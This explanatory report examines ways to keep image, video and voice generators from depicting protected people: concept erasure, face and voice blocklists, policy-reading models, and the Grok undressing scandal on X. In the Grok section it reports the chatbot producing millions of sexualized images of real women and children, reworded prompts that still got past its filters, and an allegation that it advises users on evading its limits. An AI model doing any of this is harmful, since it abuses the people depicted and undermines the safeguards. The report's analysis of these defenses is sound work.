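The rows of *B* are the values for the *M* people to keep, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number γ controls how strongly the method protects what those people share. The gate *g* is near zero when *v* doesn't resemble *t*, so the method barely changes unrelated words.

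In the two-number example, let *t* be (1, 1), let each person to keep be (1, 0), and set γ to 0.2, the value the researchers chose for celebrities. Then *d* is about (0.83, 5), which points almost entirely along the erased person's particular features. If the gate is fully open (*g* = 1), AdaVD changes a bystander's (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), removing half of the ordinary face, while CARE changes it to about (0.97, −0.16). CARE changes the erased person's (1, 1) to about (0.81, −0.14), so most of a face remains but the distinguishing part is gone.

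Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much the model's pictures of four other celebrities changed. They used FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 74.80 | 68.83 | 75.05 | 71.20 |
| SPM | 26.89 | 7.83 | 9.46 | 28.54 |
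| AdaVD | 6.68 | 5.08 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 3.29 | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.89 |

CARE didn't do better in every case. When the researchers erased Melania Trump, Hathaway's pictures changed slightly more under CARE (6.85) than under AdaVD (6.52). The results also depend on which people the method is set to keep. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, keeping people closely related to him weakened the erasure, because the method then also protected features he shared with them. A company would have to choose a suitable group of people to keep for each protected person.

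The damage can be worse when two people appear in the same picture. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) requested pictures of an erased celebrity with a second celebrity. After a version of ESD had erased Bill Clinton, the detector never recognized him, but it recognized the other celebrity in only 14.67 percent of pictures. That figure was 58.67 percent with UCE, 95.33 percent with GLoCE and 96.67 percent with the researchers' own method, NLCE. GLoCE and NLCE both try to change only the erased person's part of the picture.

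Shi and colleagues also erased ten dog breeds at once. With UCE, the other breeds were then recognizable in only 10.24 percent of pictures. With NLCE, they were recognizable in 91.90 percent, but the erased breeds were still recognizable 26.8 percent of the time. The test did not involve people, but breeds resemble one another in much the way faces do, so erasing many similar subjects together may cause the same problems.

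### Prompts that contain more than a name

Real users rarely type only a name. Pham and colleagues argue that a method trained on the prompt "Henry Cavill" alone may fail to erase him in longer prompts, where the surrounding words change the embeddings. For ESD and similar methods, they propose training on pairs such as "Henry Cavill waving" and "a man waving." Because both prompts include waving, training concentrates on the difference between Cavill and the anchor, "a man."

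Pairing prompts preserves a model's ability to depict other objects better than just varying them. In a test of the erasure method ESD on five kinds of object, adding varied prompts only for the erased object reduced correct pictures of other objects from 47 to 35 percent. Paired prompts raised the figure to 73 percent.

In the tests on people, the researchers erased ten celebrities and generated 2,000 pictures from eight groups of prompts. The simplest prompts contained only the celebrity's name. Others added an action, a companion, objects or a detailed scene, and three groups varied the framing from a close-up to the whole body. A vision-language model scored how closely each picture resembled the celebrity, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

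Paired prompts reduced the average score from 11.78 to 5.50 for ESD and from 29.45 to 13.53 for ACE, a newer method. UCE needed a different version of the technique, which lowered its score from 4.48 to 2.83 but also lowered the resemblance score for the celebrities UCE was supposed to keep, from 31.42 to 24.40. ACE preserved other people far better than UCE, scoring about 75 with or without paired prompts, but was much worse at erasing.

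The averages combine all eight groups, so they don't show whether detailed scenes leaked more than bare names. A separate experiment on Cavill varied the training prompts instead. Erasure worked best with moderately detailed prompts, which included two other elements in the scene, and the most elaborate prompts made it worse. All the celebrity prompts in these tests contained the person's name, so we can learn little from them about indirect descriptions. Wei and colleagues found most erasure methods noticeably weaker against such descriptions.

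### Erasing people from video

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends erasure to video models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method reserves a separate group of features for each person on a list of people to erase. A feature is assigned to Taylor Swift, for example, only if it responds more strongly to her than to the background or to anyone else on the list.

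When someone requests a video of Swift, her features show where she is appearing in each frame. The method then changes the noise prediction only there:

new prediction = ε(name) − *s* × *m* × [ε(name) − ε(substitute)]

Here ε(name) is the prediction for the user's prompt, and ε(substitute) is the prediction for a safe alternative. The number *s* sets the strength of the change, and the mask *m* is 1 where the person appears and 0 elsewhere. The model recalculates the mask as it generates the video, so the change can follow a moving face without altering the background.

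Wang and colleagues tested erasing Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift from two open video models, using 200 test prompts per person. On average, the GIPHY detector still recognized the erased person in 8.0 percent of videos from CogVideoX and 19.2 percent from HunyuanVideo. It recognized the other four people 58.6 and 61.5 percent of the time, respectively. Because the detector also misses people in videos from unmodified models, these last two figures help compare methods but don't measure damage on their own. VideoEraser, which edits the text embeddings, left Trump recognizable only 3.0 percent of the time, but recognition of other people was lower, at 52.1 percent.

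Nearly one failure in five on HunyuanVideo is too many for a company that has promised not to depict someone. Erasure also slowed that model in the researchers' tests on nudity, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame, because the model has to make an additional prediction at each step. The time per frame barely changed on CogVideoX.

### How the tests recognize a celebrity

Most of these results depend on the GIPHY detector, which compares a face with a fixed list of celebrities and reports the best match. It can process thousands of pictures with little effort, but it can miss a celebrity, and because it must match faces to the list, it can also give a stranger a celebrity's name. *VisualErase* reports detection rates of 4, 4 and 8 percent for its own method under three of the text attacks. Those rates came from eight pictures in total. The researchers looked at all eight and judged that none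 showed a recognizable Swift.

The test can also hide failures, because it counts an erasure as a success if the picture looks like Swift to a human viewer but slightly more like another singer to the detector. The detector can't be used to test the erasure of anyone outside its list, such as Councillor Kessling. To test hers, a company would need a face-matching program and photographs of her.

Upman and colleagues measured erasure with CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture fits its prompt. Erasing Bruce Lee lowered the score from 30.77 to 18.42. That is a large drop, but a poor fit to the prompt doesn't prove that people would no longer recognize him.

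Pham and colleagues' resemblance score is also easy to misread. Their grader gave each picture 0 to 4 points, and a single point meant that the person was almost certainly someone else. An average of 12.5 out of 100 could therefore reflect a serious failure, in which one in eight pictures showed the celebrity unmistakably, or a less serious result, in which half the pictures got one point and the rest got none.

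### From ten celebrities to thousands of requests

TEA, *VisualErase* and CARE report experiments on erasing people only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Farashah and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but only on erasing nudity from both and artistic style from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer models like these often combine text and image in shared attention layers instead of separate cross-attention, so methods that rewrite cross-attention weights don't carry over directly. TEA's method is easier to transfer because it changes only the text encoder. It is a reasonable candidate for newer models, but there is no evidence here that it would erase a person from them. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their image services, so outsiders can't run these tests on them.

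The choice of people is also narrow. TEA's largest test uses ten actors and fashion models whose first names all begin with A, including Adam Driver and Anne Hathaway. The model could already generate good likenesses of them, which makes success easy to measure. Someone who appears in only a few hundred training pictures might be easier to erase, or the model might store that person's face in a way these methods don't change.

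Computing time for each new erasure probably isn't the main obstacle. Farashah and colleagues list training times of about 2 seconds for UCE, 5 seconds for TEA, 42 minutes for ESD and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. If these times simply added up, 10,000 requests would take about 14 hours with TEA and 17 years with AdvUnlearn on one processor. *VisualErase* reports 14.2 minutes for erasing Van Gogh's style, or roughly 99 days for 10,000 similar jobs. A company could divide the work among many processors. These figures are rough, and reported times for the same method can differ widely. For erasing ten concepts with SPM, Shi and colleagues report just under two hours and Upman and colleagues more than 20, on different hardware.

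The costs that come with each request besides training may matter more:

- **Material.** TEA needs ten prompts per person, each with five name-free counterparts, which a language model can write. *VisualErase* needs pictures of the person and edited copies, and the company has to check the copies.
- **Testing.** Repeating TEA's 2,750-prompt test after every one of 10,000 requests would take 27.5 million pictures. Testing in batches would be cheaper, but new requests would have to wait for the next batch.
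- **Capacity.** EraseSAE divides its features among a fixed number of people before training, which took place on eight high-end processors. Adding someone later would probably mean retraining unless the developer had left room.
- **New models.** A company that replaces its model would have to erase everyone again and repeat the tests.

Accumulated damage is a harder problem. With TEA, recognition of other celebrities fell by about seven percentage points between one erasure and ten. That trend can't be reliably extrapolated to 10,000 erasures, because the loss might level off or accelerate. Even if each further erasure did very little harm, the total could be large, and it would affect people who never asked to be erased. Methods that add a separate module or direction for each person may avoid some of this damage, because the company can activate only those relevant to a request. But the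 company then has to work out which people are relevant, which brings back the difficulties of filtering names and descriptions.

Erasing a person from a model's weights also erases them for every user. If an actor wants only a film studio to be able to generate his face, the model's developer would need a second copy of the model or some way to switch the erasure off for that studio. Anyone who later changes their mind would have to wait for the developer to rebuild the model without their erasure.

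For Kessling, all this would probably achieve very little, because the model has no face of hers to forget.

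## Matching generated faces and voices against a list of protected people

A company can also check the finished picture for protected faces. This suits private people better than erasure does, because the company needs only a photograph of Marta Kessling to start looking for her face. The check uses ordinary face recognition, but the pictures often differ from the photographs it was designed for.

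### From a finished picture to a match

The system first searches the picture for faces. It locates a few landmarks in each face, typically the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the face to put these points in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding. Dai, Zhang and colleagues use a typical setup in *AIFR* (2026), with five landmarks, faces resized to 112 by 112 pixels, and embeddings of 512 numbers.

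The company has already put a photograph of each protected person through the same steps and stored the result as a template. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity between a new face and a template is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The system declares a match if the highest similarity reaches the threshold.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. Kessling's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0), another protected woman's is (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.5. A photorealistic picture of Kessling produces (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its similarity to her template is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the other is −0.36, so the system matches it to Kessling. A cartoon of her produces (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.48 against her template and 0.28 against the other. Kessling's template is still the closest, but 0.48 is below the threshold, so the system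 doesn't match the cartoon to her. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch the cartoon, but it would also match more pictures of strangers to protected people.

If the system finds a match and Kessling hasn't allowed this user to depict her, the company can block the picture, blur the face or replace it with a different one.

A similarity score of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which program produced it. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the U.S. standards institute that runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, explains that similarity scores are not probabilities and that the right threshold differs between programs and often between versions of the same program. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Programs from 2024 and 2025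 matched them with scores that two strangers would reach less than once in two million comparisons. One program from 2014 gave a score that strangers would reach 48 percent of the time.

A company therefore has good reason to update its program. But the new embeddings may not be comparable with the old templates, so the company may have to recompute every template from the original photographs.

### How a longer list increases wrongful blocks

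The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold. If this rate is *f*, the list has *N* templates, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unrelated face matches at least one template is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With a false-match rate of one in a million and 100,000 templates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the list and the false-match rate.

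| Templates | False-match rate of one in a million | False-match rate of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Suppose a service with 100,000 templates makes a million pictures a day, each showing one person who is not on the list. It would wrongly block about 95,000 pictures at the looser setting and 1,000 at the stricter one. Even 1,000 wrongful blocks could far exceed the number of correct ones if few users ask for protected people.

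The formula is only a guide. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out that some search programs do more than run *N* separate comparisons, so their error rates have to be measured by testing the whole search.

A threshold that seems strict for one comparison can be useless with a long list. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared nine collections of generated faces with collections of real ones, using a threshold meant to produce one false match in 1,000 comparisons. Nearly every generated face matched someone in the two largest real collections, even when the generator's developers had not used that collection. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, a face compared with hundreds of thousands of photographs is almost certain to match at least one by chance. A match at such a threshold is therefore very weak evidence that a picture depicts a particular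 person.

Face-recognition programs also disagreed widely. When the researchers compared one set of generated faces with CelebA, a collection of photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities, one program matched 97.4 percent of the faces and another only 0.3 percent. Both programs' thresholds for a match came from the same separate set of real photographs. A company should therefore set its threshold using faces from its own generator, because a threshold that works on one collection may not work on another.

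Very low false-match rates are hard to measure. Photographs of 15,000 people make about 112 million pairs, and at a rate of one in 100 million, a company would expect only about one false match among them. It could instead fit a bell curve to the similarity scores for pairs of different people and use the curve to estimate how often very high scores occur, as *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) did for rates down to one in a million. But close relatives can have unusually high scores, and a curve fitted to mostly unrelated people may underestimate how common such scores are.

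### What a stricter threshold does to misses

How many more misses a stricter threshold causes depends on how closely the pictures resemble the stored photographs.

Suppose similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A threshold of 0.33 then gives a false-match rate of about one in a million, and 0.39 gives about one in 100 million. Suppose also that ordinary photographs of a protected person score 0.7 on average against her template, while stylized portraits average 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0.33 to 0.39 increases the share missed from about 0.01 to 0.1 percent for photographs, but from about 24 to 46 percent for portraits.

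Real programs do very well on ordinary photographs. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported in 2025 that a program from Japan's NEC had an error rate of 0.07 percent in searches of 12 million mugshots. For these rankings, NIST sets the threshold so that three in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery produce a false match, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. By the formula above, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security, a French-owned supplier, announced that its program ranked first in the 12-million search.

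A list of 100,000 protected people is small by comparison. But a company may not use one of the best programs, and its pictures won't be mugshots. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a program that ranked 112th in a test comparing pairs of border photographs and missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a false-match rate of one in a million.

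Grother argues that face search will always succeed if the program is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is reasonably clear and unmanipulated. Recent programs can handle difficult photographs. Several matched a photograph of Grother in full profile to his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. However, a generated picture is not an unmanipulated photograph, so a company can't tell from NIST's results for photographs how well its check will work.

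### Differences between groups

False matches affect some groups more than others. NIST measured how often searches falsely matched someone in a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. Its examples include a rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

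Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. An East Asian woman therefore had more than three times as many chances to match someone from her own group. If most false matches occur within groups, the difference per comparison would be about 60-fold instead of 200-fold. The same adjustment would raise the 19-fold gap for West African women to about 50-fold, because the gallery contained only 10,675 of them.

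NIST warns that these rates don't carry over to other galleries. With a list of protected people, the risk would depend partly on who had enrolled. If many Korean singers joined, the system would probably block more Korean users' own portraits by mistake. A company can choose a program with smaller gaps, but it usually has to apply one threshold to everyone because it doesn't know who is in a new picture.

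NIST notes that underexposure causes more missed matches in photographs of dark-skinned people, whereas false matches between similar faces occur even in excellent photographs. A generated scene in deep shadow could therefore make a dark-skinned protected person harder to recognize.

### Twins and lookalikes

Even better programs may not be able to tell identical twins apart. If one twin is on the list, a picture of the other can score about as high against the listed twin's template as a second photograph of the listed twin would. Raising the match threshold enough to separate them could also make the system miss many real matches.

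A long list of protected people would include many who have a twin or sibling who resembles them. According to Grother, 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins, so a list of 100,000 typical Americans might contain about 700. Another 2.4 percent are fraternal twins, who also tend to resemble each other more than strangers do. Ordinary siblings add more high match scores between different people.

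If Kessling had an identical twin, protecting Kessling would also stop her sister from making portraits of herself. The company could let the sister verify her identity and exempt her account. But it would then have to trust that her pictures showed her and not Kessling, because the face check couldn't tell the two women apart. An unrelated lookalike would need the same exemption. A professional impersonator might need one too, but the impersonator's resemblance is intentional, so the company would need a rule on whether to allow it.

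### Why generated faces are harder to match

Dai and colleagues measured how well face recognition works on AI-made portraits. One test used 1,800 pictures of 100 people with makeup added by a generator, and another used 900 anime-style portraits of 50 people. They also tested pictures from other generators. They compared ArcFace, a widely used recognition program, with a version that included their correction module, AIFR.

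The table gives the percentage of true matches that reached the threshold. The false-match rates are per comparison and come from ordinary photographs.

| Pictures and generator | ArcFace, one in 1,000 | ArcFace, one in 10,000 | AIFR, one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup, FLUX-Makeup | 75.47 | 56.75 | 88.07 |
| Makeup, Stable-Makeup | 69.71 | 40.88 | 51.54 |
| Anime, InstantID | 85.15 | 75.46 | 92.52 |
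| Anime, three other generators | 64.17 | 52.25 | 60.20 |

At the stricter threshold, ArcFace missed between a quarter and three fifths of the true matches. Even that threshold would be far too loose for a long list. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, 9.5 percent of unrelated faces would match someone on a list of 1,000 templates, and practically all of them would match someone on a list of 100,000. A service that made the threshold strict enough for a long list would probably miss even more of these portraits.

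The generator may have caused some of these misses by losing the likeness when it changed the style. The researchers say such portraits are still recognizable to people, but if some are not, the table overstates how many real likenesses the recognition program would miss.

In a gallery of 152 people, ArcFace ranked the right person first for 87 percent of makeup pictures from FLUX-Makeup, but only 56.75 percent of true matches reached the stricter threshold. ArcFace often ranked the right person first with a score too low to block the picture automatically. A human reviewer could catch some of these cases, but while that might work for a few suspicious pictures, it would not work for every picture a popular service makes.

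AIFR adjusts the recognition network's intermediate values before the network produces the final embedding. A small added network estimates how much the styling has changed the face and which regions need correction. The rest of the recognition network stays the same, so a company can keep its existing templates. The improvement was large for the generators that supplied the training pictures, but only about 8 to 11 percentage points for the others. Since new generators appear often, the smaller improvement is probably the better estimate of how much AIFR would help in practice.

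A model can also make Kessling look 20 years older, and Grother lists long-term aging among the remaining causes of error for photographs. It can turn her head, which increases both misses and false matches, or place her in a crowd, where her face may be very small. Very small faces can also produce false matches, because the program may give high similarity scores to blurry faces of different people. A company can ignore faces below a certain size, but then a user can get a small likeness of Kessling and enlarge it.

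A generated face may also resemble someone only in part. A prompt for "a woman like Kessling, but younger" might produce her eyes and jaw with a different nose, and only some of her neighbors might recognize her. A threshold can't determine whether that picture uses her likeness, so the company has to decide how much resemblance its promise covers and test the threshold against human judgments.

Video requires many more comparisons than a single image. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 frames. If an unrelated face had an independent 0.1 percent chance of matching in every frame, about 21 percent of such clips would contain a false match. The real figure should be lower because neighboring frames look alike. A company can reduce false matches further by averaging the embeddings across frames or requiring several frames to match, but the system might then miss a likeness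 that is clear for only half a second.

### Asking a multimodal model who is in the picture

Instead of comparing embeddings, a company can ask a multimodal model, which processes both images and text, whether the picture shows a public figure. The model can use clues besides the face, such as a uniform or a podium. It also needs no registry for people it already recognizes, but it probably wouldn't recognize Kessling.

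*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested three multimodal models on generated pictures, including pictures of five public figures. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 82.9 percent of the public-figure pictures, GPT-4o 61.5 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 60.4 percent. GPT-4o scored low partly because it refused to respond to 40 of these pictures. It detected 78.2 percent of the rest. A company could withhold any picture the model refused to assess, although this might block some permitted pictures. Qwen never refused, but it often failed to recognize less prominent people.

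The test did not penalize false alarms, so a model that flagged every picture would have scored 100 percent. It also treated each picture as showing the person named in the prompt, so if the generator drew someone else, a correct answer counted as a miss. The results are useful for comparing these models, but they don't show how many legitimate pictures each would block.

Multimodal models are more useful for deciding whether a recognized person may appear in a particular picture. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply a written policy supplied with each image. The benchmark pairs the same image with different policies, so a picture might be permitted under one and forbidden under another. The larger version of the model was right 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 89.0 percent for people.

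The benchmark also measures whether a model changes its answer when the policy requires it. A model gets credit for a pair of policies only if it is right about both. PolicyShiftGuard scored 72.1 on this measure and Gemini 50.6. PolicyShiftGuard also took only 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Gemini. But its accuracy fell from 86.3 percent on the kinds of policy used in training to 69.9 percent on new ones. The overall scores cover seven subjects, including nudity, violence and scam text, so they don't measure how well the model would enforce one person's wishes.

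A company could combine the two methods by using face embeddings to find Kessling and a policy-reading model to apply her rules. She might allow campaign posters but forbid pictures of her drinking or taking money. Combining the methods would avoid some wrongful blocks, but the policy-reading model could approve a picture she had forbidden. The combination would not help if the face matcher missed her.

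Neither method should be the only protection against a determined user. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that small image changes have defeated a commercial public-figure check.

### Blocking, blurring or replacing the face

Blocking is the simplest response to a match, but the user loses the whole picture even if the protected person is one face in a crowd. Blurring the face keeps the rest of the scene, but Kessling's hair, clothes and surroundings might still identify her, especially to people in her town.

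Singh and colleagues propose replacing the person instead. Their system, ReVision, uses a multimodal model to describe the forbidden subject, suggest a substitute and draw a box around the area to change. For a picture of Donald Trump, the substitute might be an unidentified politician. An image editor then works out which parts of the picture belong to the subject, and ReVision allows changes only where those parts fall inside the box:

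final edit area = editor's selected area ∩ box

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two areas. Without the box, an edit meant for Brad Pitt also changed the man next to him. The box prevents changes elsewhere in the picture, but it cannot fully protect a bystander partly inside it.

The researchers checked the results with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector. Before replacement, its average confidence that a picture showed the intended person ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for Brad Pitt, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. After replacement, it was 0.00 for all four. This is strong evidence that the editing works on these famous faces, but the system doesn't edit pictures that the first model fails to flag.

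In a separate study, 35 students judged 18 original pictures and 18 edited ones. They recognized the forbidden content in about 96 percent of judgments on the originals and 10 percent on the edited pictures, or 15 percent counting vague answers such as "superhero". The results combine public figures with cartoon characters, weapons, nudity and other subjects, so they don't give a recognition rate for people alone.

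Gemini took a median of 7.2 seconds to examine a picture, and each replacement edit added one or two seconds. Qwen took 1.6 seconds on the researchers' own hardware, but it missed more public figures.

When a user asks for a portrait of herself, the system might wrongly match her face to a protected person's. If it replaces the face, she receives a picture of someone else instead of an unexplained refusal. The company should tell her that it changed the face and give her a way to object.

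### Voice blocklists

A voice blocklist works the same way. The system finds the speech in a recording, separates the speakers, and compares an embedding of each voice with the templates of protected people. Two recordings of the same person should have similar embeddings even when the words are different.

The list-size arithmetic is the same for voices as for faces, but NIST's face results don't show whether a voice program could achieve a false-match rate of one in a million without missing many protected people. Grother's overview of NIST's tests lists speaker recognition as a one-to-one comparison, which is easier than searching a long list.

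If a user uploads a recording to copy, a voice-cloning service can check the voice before generating anything. If the recording matches Kessling's template, the service can ask for proof that she consented, for example by asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and comparing that recording with the upload. This would make it harder to use an old council speech, although someone with another cloning tool could generate the new sentence.

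A music or video generator may produce a familiar voice without any uploaded recording, as the record companies suing Suno allege it did with ABBA, so its developer has to check the finished audio. Short clips contain little speech to compare, and music or overlapping speakers can hide the features a voice-matching program needs. Singing, whispering or shouting can also make a voice differ from the calm recording on file. The developer would have to test all these conditions on its own generator, because good results for clear speech might not carry over to them.

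Live audio makes the choice of threshold harder. A voice assistant starts playing its answer before it has generated the whole recording. If the system needs three seconds of speech for a reliable comparison, the user may hear three seconds of Kessling's voice before the system stops it. Waiting for the check would prevent this but slow every conversation.

A video service also has to decide how to combine face and voice checks. Suppose each check wrongly matches 0.1 percent of unrelated people, and the errors are independent. Blocking a video when either check finds a match would wrongly stop about 0.2 percent of videos of unrelated people. Requiring both to match would wrongly stop at most one in a million, but it would let through a fake of Kessling's voice over a photograph of the town hall.

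## Protecting people whose photographs are uploaded for editing

A user who uploads a photo of Marta Kessling gives the model her face directly, so filtering her name, erasing her from the model's weights or deleting her from the training data would do little to prevent the edit.

*No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of copying a face from photographs. Training-based methods fine-tune a model on a few pictures of one person, which takes computing power and careful adjustment. Training-free methods use an encoder to turn the face in a photograph into an embedding. One of them, IP-Adapter, feeds this embedding into the model's cross-attention layers alongside the text and leaves the weights unchanged. The encoder's developers trained it on a very large collection of images, so it can represent the face of someone who wasn't in that collection. An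 editing program can also leave the face alone and redraw only the clothes or background, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the face.

Anyone with a photograph online is a possible target, but a registry lists only people who knew to enroll. If 100,000 people in a country of 50 million enrolled and users chose their targets at random, the registry would cover one target in 500. The real share would probably be higher, because famous people are more likely to enroll and to be targeted. Still, more than half of the sexual fakes that Cui and colleagues examined depicted people who were not celebrities.

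### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. The Independent reports that on December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Users could ask Grok's account to change a picture, and it posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok.

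One of the two best estimates of scale comes from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

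The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and classified 12,995 as sexualized, which scales up to about three million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results. CCDH's count includes men and children and treats underwear and swimwear as sexualized, which may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

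CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, an estimate based on so few images is imprecise, and the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Later accounts often present 23,000 as a minimum, which the sample doesn't support.

Neither estimate shows how many people were victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some pictures may show people who wanted them, as Musk did, and one woman may appear in many. But a third study, by the research group AI Forensics, found a similar pattern after examining 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. According to Computer Weekly, 53 percent of what it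 found showed people in "minimal attire," and 81 percent of those people presented as women.

The people in these pictures ranged from celebrities to schoolchildren. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists Taylor Swift and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among those in CCDH's sample, along with a child who had taken a selfie before school. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over similar images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that abusers used one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photographs. A registry might well include Swift, but few families would think to enroll a child before the child had been targeted.

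### What X restricted and what later checks found

X's first restriction, on January 8, limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but did not protect anyone from users who paid. About a week later, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also said Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing where such pictures are illegal.

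Conger and colleagues found gaps within days. The account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* found that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests, but reworded ones still worked. It also reported that Grok still undressed men, so the filters didn't protect everyone the rule covered.

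In June 2026, WIRED checked hundreds of public links to images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Social Media Today reports that dozens led to sexualized material, some of which people had recently shared on X. *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the investigation, adds that the material showed famous women and at least one political figure. Some of it looked synthetic and some photorealistic. Other companies' services refused some of the prompts that Grok Imagine accepted. After WIRED contacted xAI and X, some of the pages stopped opening and X removed the posts.

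WIRED's check shows that Grok's protections still failed in June, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody outside xAI knows how many requests the service refused. The links may also be unrepresentative, because results don't become public automatically. Researchers told WIRED that undressing real people with Grok had become harder since January. The celebrity videos are weak evidence about private people, because the model may have learned the famous faces in training instead of taking them from uploads.

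### The regulators' responses

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its assessment of the risks to British users before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that the Act has limitations when applied to AI chatbots.

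The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." The investigation still had no outcome on December 3, 2026, almost a year after the images appeared.

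The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) reached a conclusion sooner, finding on June 11 that X Corp. and xAI had broken the country's privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. People who had posted pictures for unrelated reasons had not validly consented, because they could not have expected anyone to use them this way, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies accepted some of the commissioner's recommendations, but Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that they refused to suspend the tool until adequate safeguards were in place.

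On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued X, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), and SpaceX, which owns both. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that the companies deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. They also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and advises users on how to get around its limits. These claims have not yet gone to trial. In May, SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending claims, including some over Grok.

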